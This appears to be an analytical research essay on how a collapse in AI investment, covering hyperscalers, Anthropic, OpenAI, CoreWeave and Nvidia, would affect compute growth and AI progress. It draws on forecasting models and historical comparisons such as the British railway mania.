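The hyperscalers can also borrow. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jim Fontanelli, an analyst at Arete Research, expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate. That third of the money would have to come from reserves, bonds or new shares. If they borrowed all of it at 6%, they would pay $36 billion a year in interest. Microsoft alone made nearly $134 billion in profit last year, so the four companies could carry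 the debt even if the data centres earned far less than planned, though their shareholders would probably lose patience before their lenders did.

Oracle and SpaceX are less able to keep funding losses. Oracle plans to spend $90 billion to $95 billion this fiscal year, up from $55.7 billion last year, and to raise about $40 billion through debt and shares, according to International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). It has $664 billion of contracted future revenue, but *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* puts its contract with OpenAI at about $300 billion, so up to 45% of that revenue may depend on one customer. SpaceX raised $86 billion when it listed its shares in June, which is less than a year of capex at its 2026 rate.

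### Developers that rely on investors

Anthropic became the first of the leading model developers to list on Wall Street when its shares began trading on 19 November. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest sum in any share listing, according to Gulf News' *AI giant Anthropic achieves historic $1.75 trillion valuation on first trading day*. The banks that ran the sale had an option to buy more shares, which could raise the total to about $93.5 billion. Anthropic already held about $131 billion, so even without that option it has about $212 billion. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, more than four times that amount.

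How long that money lasts depends on how much Anthropic can slow its spending. If revenue grew by only 4% a month, the compute bill kept quadrupling every year, and other costs stayed at about 45 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would lose about $25 billion in the third quarter of 2027 and use up the $212 billion in the spring of 2028. If it instead stopped increasing its compute in that 2027 quarter, when the bill had reached $40 billion, it would break even about two years later with roughly $50 billion left. Its long-term contracts may not allow it to stop so abruptly.

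OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), although some of that may not be cash. It has promised to buy around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that would be $188 billion a year, more than five times OpenAI's revenue this year.

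OpenAI expects revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. If it starts 2027 at its present annual run rate of $50 billion, it will have to grow by almost 12% every month and end the year at a run rate of about $190 billion. That growth would follow two months in which it hardly grew.

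A bad case for OpenAI looks much like Anthropic's. If its revenue stayed at $12.5 billion a quarter and its adjusted costs kept rising by $4.1 billion each quarter, it would use up $130 billion in early 2028. But freezing spending would help OpenAI less than Anthropic, which is already close to breaking even. OpenAI would still lose about $12.5 billion a quarter and run out of money in two and a half years.

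OpenAI is trying to raise $20 billion, which would cover less than five months of losses at the rate TechCentral.ie reports, about $13.5 billion a quarter. Backers have doubted the valuation, and some advisers described an unprecedented lack of interest among wealthy private clients. OpenAI also has no official credit rating, which makes loans expensive, and it has put off its stock market listing until the first half of 2027.

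Some critics complain that OpenAI's spending commitments aren't binding. If they are right, OpenAI can last longer than the $750 billion figure suggests. The loss would then fall on Oracle and other suppliers, which have borrowed to build data centres for it.

### Neoclouds and their lenders

Neoclouds have no large older business, and most have little cash. CoreWeave (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion and an operating profit of $207 million. Its interest bill was $846 million, four times the operating profit, and its net loss was $709 million. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) puts the company's debt at about $47 billion and its planned capital spending for 2026 at $37 billion to $39 billion, almost three times the year's expected revenue.

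CoreWeave is paying about 7% a year on that debt, judging by its third-quarter interest. Its bonds yielded almost 18% in late November. At that rate, the same debt would cost about $2.1 billion a quarter, nearly all of CoreWeave's $2.26 billion in adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. CoreWeave can survive the higher rate for a while because it doesn't apply to old loans with fixed terms. But it would ruin a company that had to replace most of its loans or borrow heavily to expand.

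Nitin Agrawal, CoreWeave's finance chief, has therefore ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company at current yields through 2027. Unsecured lenders have no claim on particular chips or contracts if the borrower fails. Instead, the company expected to collect about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, roughly what it spends on building in a quarter. Customers who pay in advance are in effect lending to CoreWeave, and they suffer if it can't deliver.

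They accept these terms because computing power is scarce. International Business Times Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) reports that CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter. A new contract therefore costs about 38% more than it did in June. Rents for some of its older chips rose by 30% to 50% in one quarter. The company had $132.5 billion of promised future revenue at the end of September.

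Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on shares falling, argues that this is still a poor business. He estimates that CoreWeave earns 2% to 3% a year before tax on its invested capital. If he is right, that is less than the cost of its debt, which is about 7% a year. CoreWeave says it will be profitable in 2028. Higher rents help, but many of its machines are committed to contracts signed before rents rose.

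Brett Knoblauch, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, argued that fewer new data centres would make CoreWeave's existing capacity more valuable, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Climbs 8% After-Hours* (2026). That would happen if the supply of chips fell behind demand. But if developers ran out of money and rented fewer chips, rents would fall and CoreWeave would struggle to repay its lenders.

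### How Nvidia's money comes back to it

Some of the money in the industry is circular, because some suppliers invest in customers who then spend the money on the suppliers' products. In January 2026, for example, Nvidia announced that it had bought $2 billion of shares in CoreWeave, one of its customers.

CoreWeave can use an investment like Nvidia's $2 billion share purchase to support further borrowing. Suppose it borrows another $4 billion and spends the whole $6 billion on data centres. If servers take 60% of the money, as in Epoch AI's estimate of data-centre costs, CoreWeave would spend $3.6 billion on them. Much of that would go back to Nvidia, which supplies most of CoreWeave's chips. Nvidia would record the chip sales as revenue and the $2 billion of shares as an asset rather than a cost.

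CoreWeave then rents the machines to developers, including OpenAI. Banks lend to CoreWeave partly because those customers have signed contracts. OpenAI spends more than it earns, so it pays some of the rent with investors' money. Nvidia has agreed to invest in OpenAI too.

Nvidia also bears some of the risk that nobody rents the machines. CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to buy its unsold capacity until 2032, in an order initially worth $6.3 billion. When worries about CoreWeave's debt spread in October 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said CoreWeave didn't need a financial backstop (Ma, 2026, *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*). But the 2025 agreement already worked like a backstop for part of CoreWeave's capacity.

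The chips and computing power are real, and everyone in the chain can make money if users eventually pay enough for what OpenAI does with them. But if OpenAI stopped renting computing power, Nvidia could lose chip orders, have to pay for idle machines and see its shares in OpenAI and CoreWeave lose value. The CoreWeave shares it bought in January had fallen 44% by 10 November, a loss of about $880 million. The European Central Bank has warned that such links make AI debt even harder to assess, according to Daily Sabah.

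Circular deals can also keep customers funded after ordinary lenders stop lending to them. If a machine that sells for a dollar costs Nvidia 30 cents to make, then investing a dollar in a customer who spends it on that machine costs Nvidia 30 cents. Nvidia can therefore take more risk on CoreWeave than a bank can, at least while no better-funded customer wants the same machine. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, expects prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to fund most of the company's spending in 2027.

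### The autumn of 2026

The fall in share prices that began in October tested all of these payers at once. The Nasdaq reached a record on 6 October. Ten days later, investors worried about the industry's borrowing sold technology shares, and neocloud shares fell especially hard, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* (2026). Bond yields had reached their highest level in more than 20 years, which made all borrowing more expensive. Ma quotes investment strategist Dan Greenhaus, who expected rising rates to expose the most speculative parts of the build-out first and said "right now that's CoreWeave".

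Investors then sold shares in stronger companies. Alphabet's market value fell by almost $500 billion after it published its results in late October. On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq-100 index together lost more than $1 trillion. The Nasdaq fell another 5.28% on 20 November, erasing its gains for the year, and by then the seven best-known technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion in about six weeks, according to Daily Sabah. On 25 November, the Nasdaq-100 briefly stood 20% below its October record. An index of chip makers was more than 43% below its June peak, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that owns part of OpenAI, fell 14% in a day, according to CNA.

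Doubts about AI profits explain only part of this. Investors were also reacting to proposed tariffs, higher inflation, midterm elections that raised the prospect of more regulation and fewer data centres, and Huang's resignation from Nvidia. Shares in some profitable hardware makers fell even after the companies raised their forecasts.

The fall affected access to money unevenly, as Anthropic's listing shows. Its shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, even though the Nasdaq and S&P 500 both fell by more than 2% that day. Within a week the shares had fallen as low as $73.85, 11% below the offer price. The new shareholders had lost about $9 billion on paper, but Anthropic kept the money it had raised. A lower share price would hurt the company only if it wanted to sell more shares or use them to pay staff.

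By 3 December, the shares had recovered to about $120, 45% above the offer price, according to Hindustan Times. Under30CEO's *OpenAI Valuation Pressure Grows as Its Mega Round Stalls* (2026) gives a market value of around $1.4 trillion at about the same time, which seems too low for that share price. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion including employees' options and similar claims, but only $1.1 trillion without them. If the $1.4 trillion figure excludes them, it implies a share price of about $106, which is plausible because the price was rising quickly.

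The market did make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. It had to sell 5.4% of the company, at a value of $1.5 trillion, to raise $81.3 billion. At the nearly $2 trillion in earlier projections, it could have sold about 4.1%. Still, Anthropic, whose revenue was growing fast, raised a record sum in the middle of the sell-off, while OpenAI struggled to raise a quarter as much and CoreWeave gave up on unsecured bonds.

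### What companies actually cut

By early December, few companies had cancelled orders or reduced their budgets. SoftBank made the clearest retreat. According to Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders*, it cancelled reservations for more than 13 gigawatts of gas turbines meant to power data centres, at a cost of $3.7 billion. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion a gigawatt, data centres using 13 gigawatts would have cost about $500 billion. But turbines are in short supply, so other builders may take SoftBank's place in the queue, and the industry could lose much less capacity than SoftBank gave up.

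Microsoft is the only hyperscaler that appears to have reduced its budget. International Business Times Australia reports that it trimmed its 2026 forecast from earlier guidance of about $190 billion, and Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the new figure at about $170 billion. InternetUA, however, reports that Microsoft confirmed its plans. A $20 billion cut would be only 2.4% of the $828 billion that the five companies may spend. A company can also lower its forecast because equipment is arriving late, even if it still wants as much.

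Amazon and Alphabet, by contrast, kept their spending plans, and Meta raised the bottom of its range. Alphabet expects its capex to rise "significantly" again in 2027. CoreWeave raised the low end of its planned spending to $37 billion in November, during the sell-off. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that Wall Street analysts have lowered their spending forecasts for the industry, but that companies that rent out chips say they have customers lined up for years. Companies set their own budgets and can spend more next year than analysts forecast.

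So far, expensive financing has affected who funds construction more than how much gets built. CoreWeave's customers and suppliers have replaced some of its lenders as sources of funding, and the hyperscalers have used reserves and new debt. But a cut that a board decided on in November might not show up in spending until well into 2027.

Oracle's shares fell almost 5% and CoreWeave's 7% in overnight trading before the market opened on 4 December, after reports that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. South Korea's main share index, which includes large memory makers, dropped 5.2% that day, according to NDTV Profit. Oracle publishes its results in mid-December and will have to explain how secure its OpenAI contract is.

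### Whether governments could take over

Governments could in principle keep funding AI long after private investors had left. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that American developers would respond to a crash by seeking more defence and national security work. They have started, but on a small scale. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the combined maximum of $800 million would cover about a week of OpenAI's recent losses.

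In August 2025, the American government also agreed to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded. The deal was meant to support chip manufacturing in the United States rather than an AI developer, and the sum is about 1% of what the five companies may invest this year.

A guarantee would provide more support for less money. If a developer defaulted on a guaranteed loan, the government would repay the lenders. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $100 billion, and lenders demand 10% interest without a guarantee but only 5% with one. The guarantee saves the developer $5 billion a year and costs the government nothing at first. If there is a 20% chance of default, and lenders would otherwise lose half their money in a default, the guarantee would eventually cost the government $10 billion on average.

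Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested in November 2025 that a federal "backstop" could lower the cost of financing data centres. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, answered that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other developers would replace any that failed. Friar withdrew the word "backstop", and Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

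Sacks's argument makes sense when one developer fails and its rivals are healthy, but it applies less well to a crash that hits developers, cloud companies and lenders together. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that trouble at the big technology companies could spread through the wider economy. A government might then rescue lenders to protect savings and jobs, with little concern for whether AI models kept improving.

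China already mixes state investment, subsidies and private money, and Chatham House thinks this would protect Chinese developers better from a crash. The third phase of China's national chip fund, registered in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a national AI fund set up in 2025 has 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Both are meant to last for years, but together they hold less than the five American companies spend in a month. Local governments and state-owned banks and telecoms companies also pay for computing.

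The Gulf states have more money to invest. Their sovereign wealth funds held roughly $5 trillion in 2025, though much of it was in property, companies and other assets that they couldn't sell quickly. Computer Weekly's *What happens if Silicon Valley's AI investment bubble bursts?* calls these funds "bottomless" and suggests that the Gulf states could keep OpenAI going after a crash. But paying for the five companies' $828 billion of capex every year would use up the funds in about six years. A more realistic commitment might be 5% of their assets, or $250 billion. That would pay for less than four months of the five companies' capex, but it could cover OpenAI's adjusted losses for almost six years at the third-quarter rate.

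| Public money | Amount | Share of $828 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts with four developers, 2025 | Up to $0.8 billion | 0.1% |
| American stake in Intel, 2025 | $8.9 billion | 1% |
| China's latest chip fund and its AI fund | About $55 billion, over many years | 7% |
| 5% of Gulf sovereign funds | About $250 billion, once | 30% |
| American defence spending | About $1 trillion a year | 121% |

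No state has committed anything close to what private companies now spend. To replace their capex directly, the United States would have to spend almost as much as it does on its armed forces. Guarantees would be a more plausible way to sustain private investment. At the same odds as before, guaranteeing a full year of the five companies' capex would be expected to cost $83 billion. But a crash would hit many borrowers at once, and if all of them defaulted, the government would owe $414 billion.

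Keeping one frontier developer in business would be much easier. OpenAI's adjusted loss, at its third-quarter rate, is about $44 billion a year, roughly 4% of American defence spending. A government that thought a leading AI developer essential to its security could afford that for a long time, but someone would also have to keep building the developer's data centres.

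## How much progress depends on growing computing power

If developers cut their spending, AI progress would depend more on better algorithms, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Better algorithms would limit the slowdown only if researchers could keep finding them without a growing supply of compute.

### A model of compute and time horizon

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's computing power for R&D grew at nearly the same rate.

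Their model links the two trends with a pair of equations. The time horizon, Y, depends on the compute used in training, C, and the quality of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

A developer that doubles A gets as much from its chips as if it had doubled C. F is the rule that turns the product, called effective compute, into a time horizon. Algorithms improve through experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

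Here dA/dt is the speed of improvement, ∝ means "is proportional to" and E is the compute spent on experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That growth stays constant only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, so in the long run

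growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

Steady algorithmic progress therefore needs ever more experiments. Suppose that training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, and that each extra 1% of effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%, with γ constant. Then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute.

Only the last term can change, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

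Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models to check whether γ is constant. Each family contains models of several sizes built with the same methods, so differences in time horizon within a family should come from compute. A single slope fitted both families well, with an R² of 0.906 (1 is a perfect fit). The larger Llama models were trained on the same text as the smaller ones, which is an inefficient way to use extra compute. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949. The estimated slope was 0.454, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

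This check supports only the equation for Y. It doesn't test whether algorithms would improve more slowly with fewer experiments. It also covers only two model families, and the time horizon rises a little less steeply among the largest models.

### When compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect of a slowdown using OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which stay close to the past trend until about 2028 and then fall below it. Under these projections, models would complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would if the trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress they require would come after the slowdown begins. Delays would also be longer if the returns to training compute decline at larger scales, and the Llama and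 Qwen results offer some evidence of this. In that case, the delay for week-long tasks would be seven years instead of two.

Those dates are outdated because the forecast assumed the doubling time would stay at seven months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. For a model with a time horizon of 16 hours to reach a month of work, or 167 hours, its horizon would have to grow 10.4-fold. That is about 3.4 doublings, which would take 13.5 months at the recent pace. If compute growth halved, each doubling would take eight months and the total would be 27 months.

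Halving the growth of compute is milder than it sounds. If compute has been growing fourfold a year, half that growth is twofold a year, and spending would still have to rise. Even flat spending buys more compute each year because chips improve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about fourfold a year and the growth of investment in hardware at about 2.5-fold, which leaves 1.6-fold for better chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, uses a lower figure of 1.3-fold. The model gives these results if the time horizon now doubles every four months on fourfold growth:

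| Yearly growth in R&D compute | Time horizon doubles every | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold, the recent trend | 4 months | 13.5 months |
| 2-fold, half the trend | 8 months | 27 months |
| 1.6-fold, flat spending with faster chip progress | 12 months | 40 months |
| 1.3-fold, flat spending with slower chip progress | 21 months | 6 years |

The lower rows are a little pessimistic, because algorithmic progress would take a while to slow to its new pace. Progress also depends on researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added staff to the model and let OpenAI's workforce keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The 27 months would become just under 25. But a developer that couldn't afford chips would probably hire fewer people too.

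### When compute stops growing or falls

If E stays flat, the equation for algorithms becomes dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β). Algorithms still improve, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so their percentage growth shrinks every year. When β is 1, A rises by the same amount each year instead of growing exponentially.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have recently improved about 3.5-fold a year. If A is 1 today and compute keeps growing, A reaches 3.5 after one year, 12 after two and 150 after four. With flat compute and β at 1, A starts improving at the same speed but reaches only 2.25, 3.5 and 6 over the same periods. The next table converts these figures into time horizons, starting from 16 hours. The conversion uses the slope of 0.454 and the older seven-month doubling time, which fits the other estimates. The last column shows the results if the difficulty of finding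 improvements rises more slowly.

| Time horizon in hours | Compute keeps growing | Flat compute, β = 1 | Flat compute, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 52 | 23 | 25 |
| After 2 years | 172 | 28 | 33 |
| After 4 years | 1,860 | 36 | 50 |

Progress continues, but the exponential trend ends. At first, the time horizon grows about half as fast as before, which is close to what Ho and colleagues estimated for fixed training compute. In this model, however, the pace starts to fall immediately.

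A fall in compute is much worse. Suppose a developer halves the compute for both its training runs and its experiments, with β and λ at 1. With today's algorithms, its next model would have a 27% shorter time horizon than its current one. The developer would need algorithms twice as good just to match the current model's time horizon, and finding them would take 19 months with half the compute for experiments.

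OpenAI could cut its computing power without its models getting worse if it cut only experiments. Final training runs took only about a tenth of its R&D compute spending in 2024, so if it had halved the total but kept those runs at full size, it would still have had 44% of its compute for experiments. By the same arithmetic, its models' time horizon would have been 22% longer a year later, compared with 45% longer if the whole budget had stayed flat.

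### Whether experiments set the pace

These results depend on the assumption that compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress. Barnett tested something close to this by listing 36 improvements to pre-training, the initial phase of training, that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated how much compute the researchers who introduced it had used. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2 did in 2019, or no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed hardly any compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

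A developer that had to drop some experiments could therefore keep many useful ones by first dropping those that need the most computing power. But useful experiments that need little computing power are getting scarcer. Among improvements that needed significant computation, the computation needed rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical improvement in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, which is still a small fraction of what a leading developer uses. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, and his count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a breakthrough.

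Whether more researchers can make up for missing compute is also unsettled. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this in two ways and gets opposite answers. The baseline estimate suggests that extra research labour substitutes well for compute. The second estimate, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggests that it hardly substitutes at all. If a new method needs a test on a model near the frontier's size, extra researchers can't run that test without enough chips.

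### Whether better algorithms need larger models

Flat compute could also slow progress by making good algorithms less useful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce a well-known estimate that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with newer and older components and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy.

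Most of the components Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than a twofold improvement. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, an older kind of network, but the components together gave only 7.9-fold. Even after they added published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, such as better training data, the total was 76-fold.

They then trained both LSTMs and transformers, the design behind today's language models, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy accuracy target to 29-fold at a harder one. If this pattern holds up to the compute budgets of 2023, the total gain is about 3,360-fold. Two changes that help more at larger scale account for 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. They are the transformer and a better split of compute between model size and amount of training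 text.

On this evidence, some apparent algorithmic progress comes from running the same methods on more chips. A developer that trained larger transformers every year would appear to gain ever more efficiency over an LSTM, even if its researchers discovered nothing. That part of the gain would end as soon as compute stopped growing, rather than slowing gradually as in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

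The transformer also shows that a method can take little computing power to discover even when using it to the full takes a lot. According to Barnett, its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. Gundlach and colleagues warn that other methods might look unimpressive in small tests, so researchers with few chips could overlook them.

Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure extrapolates far beyond that size. They also didn't experiment with training data or with newer techniques that teach models to reason at length. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, fitted equations to the results of published models and found that methods that help more at larger scale had contributed very little. The controlled experiments better isolate the effect of one method, but the published results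 cover much larger models, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

### Whether AI could do the research instead

If AI systems did more of the research, algorithms might keep improving without more money. Recent trends give some reason to think that progress depends on more than compute. If time horizons grow in proportion to R&D compute, the fall in their doubling time from seven months to four should mean that compute growth has risen from 3.3-fold to eightfold a year. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is growing only about 3.3-fold a year. AI's help with research might explain the difference, but so might new training methods or leading developers' larger share of the chips.

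Cunningham and colleagues ask when that help would be enough for progress to speed up on its own, with no growth in staff or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On this scale, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7. Their condition is

(return to research) × (research gained per point) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1.

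They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This means developers have had to double their research effort to keep up the same pace each time algorithms became twice as efficient. They set the final term at 6.5, which means doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Each point must therefore add about 15% (1/6.5) to research effort.

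Engineers at Anthropic reported that an early version of its Mythos model made them four times as productive. Capabilities had risen by roughly 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers wasn't clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). At that rate, each time algorithms become twice as efficient, AI adds about 48% to research effort, less than the 100% needed to keep up the pace.

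AI's help could still partly offset a shortage of compute. In the earlier case, where compute is flat and β is 1, the time horizon reaches 36 hours after four years. Adding the 9% effect raises that to about 53 hours. With a 15% effect, algorithms would keep improving 3.5-fold a year and the time horizon would reach about 156 hours. Both are far below the model's 1,860 hours if compute keeps growing.

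The 9% may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. Helping people with their tasks also speeds up research less than the tasks themselves, because research needs experiments too. But the effect seems to be growing as models improve. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

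A developer also can't replace lost experiments simply by running more AI agents. In a METR test described by Cunningham and colleagues, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the easy improvements cheaply but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI replacing research staff in more detail, but it leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't show how much a funding crash would matter.

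AI assistance itself is cheap enough for most developers to keep using. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's AI use rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. At that rate, AI use by 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year would cost $150 million, less than 2% of OpenAI's estimated spending on R&D compute in 2025.

Poor returns would also weaken a different feedback loop, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which lead to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in an extension of their model. If AI systems improved but customers wouldn't pay much more for them, only the research loop would be left.

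### Whether scarcity would help

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that a shortage of money would improve AI research, in a New York Times essay that Low (2025) reposted in *Why A Bursting Bubble Would Make AI More Effective, Productive*. He draws on directed technical change, the theory that people invent ways to save whatever has become scarce. The energy crisis of the 1970s led to more efficient engines and better-insulated homes. After the Mississippi flood of 1927 drove away up to four fifths of families in some counties, landowners there adopted tractors faster than those in neighbouring counties.

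Frey sees the same pattern in AI. The expert systems of the 1980s, which followed thousands of hand-written rules, proved expensive and limited, and their failure pushed researchers towards programs that learn from examples. More recently, DeepSeek built competitive models with few chips while American export controls restricted its supply. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* also uses this example. *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don’t grieve just yet*, in The Indian Express, revived the argument in November, after Huang resigned from Nvidia.

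The flood is Frey's best historical evidence because the neighbouring counties show what happened without it. But the landowners bought machines that already existed, and the shortage of farm workers didn't stop manufacturers from designing tractors. A shortage of chips, however, would hold back the research meant to reduce the need for them.

DeepSeek is a closer comparison, but its roughly tenfold saving with V3 would replace only about 20 months of fourfold annual growth in compute. To make up for flat compute indefinitely, developers would need another tenfold saving about every 20 months, on top of the improvements they already make.

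Cunningham and colleagues offer a more promising version of the argument. They illustrate the dependence on scale with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone changes nothing, while doubling both raises capability to 400. If AI worked like this, ingenuity could not make up for flat compute. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their employers kept buying more chips. If the buying stopped, they would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs. Barnett likewise thinks researchers would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ones earlier.

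Universities have been short of chips all along, so their experience gives some evidence of how well that search might go. The 76-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale took 11 years, or about 1.5-fold a year. Progress might be faster if the leading developers' researchers joined the search, but it would have to be several times faster to replace the gains from growing compute.

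### Moving chips from customers to research

A developer that can't buy more chips can still use a larger share of its existing chips for research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a similar choice, although in its model the total supply of compute doubles every six months. The model divides that supply at each point in time among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. It assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace.

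Going by its accounts for the first half of 2026, Anthropic could raise research's share of its compute from about 66% to 93%, or 1.4-fold, by moving all the compute that serves its customers to research. Under the square-root assumption, progress would be about 19% faster. The company would lose all its sales in exchange for a one-time gain in research compute, equal to three months' growth if compute normally grows fourfold a year.

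A cheaper option for OpenAI is to move the chips that serve free users to research. In 2025, it spent about half as much on computing for free users as on computing for R&D. Moving those chips would speed up progress by about 22%, but OpenAI would lose its modest advertising revenue and many people who might later have paid for ChatGPT.

If demand fell, a developer might still be contractually required to pay for chips its customers no longer used. It could use those chips for experiments without giving up any revenue, for as long as it could pay for them. When demand is strong, moving chips from customers to experiments means giving up revenue. Google can afford that, but a developer that depends on investors would be losing the revenue that persuades them to keep investing.

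## What a collapse would leave behind

If a developer or cloud company went bankrupt, its chips, buildings and models would still exist. A buyer could use them without needing to earn back what the first owner spent. People who expect AI to do well after a crash often cite railways and the internet, which both kept growing after their investors had lost fortunes. Earlier cuts in AI funding are a third comparison.

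| | British railways, 1840s | Telecoms fibre, late 1990s | AI research, 1970s and 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the money built | About 4,000 miles of line | 80 to 100 million miles of fibre | Programs, methods and specialised computers |
| Who lost | Owners of ordinary shares | Shareholders and lenders | Researchers and makers of those computers |
| Use afterwards | Nearly every line stayed open | 5–15% of the fibre was in use after four years | Other researchers and companies reused the methods |
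| Time until heavy spending returned | 10 to 15 years | About 10 years | 8 to 10 years after the cuts of the 1970s |

### Railways that ruined their investors

In the 1840s, Britain's Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of new railway, and companies had built roughly half of it by the early 1850s. The cost came to about £160 million, or roughly 30% of a year's national output. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko compares that to $4 trillion or $5 trillion in the American economy when he was writing (Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*).

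Promoters told investors that a mile of railway would cost £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year. According to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), the real cost was 50% to 100% higher, and most new lines took in only £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. At the midpoints of these ranges, yearly revenue was 3.6% of the building cost instead of the promised 10%, and the companies had to pay running expenses out of that. An index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

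When Britain's railway bubble burst, individual investors bore nearly all of the loss, and most regretted investing, while the major banks escaped. Odlyzko explains in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* that the trains kept running because fares and freight still covered operating costs. Britain ended up with the best transport network in the world.

New investment fell sharply but didn't stop. Railway companies raised about £32 million a year during the mania and about £11 million a year in the 1850s, based on figures in *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022). The lower amount was still enough to lengthen the network by 58% in ten years. Investment returned to its earlier level only with another mania in the 1860s.

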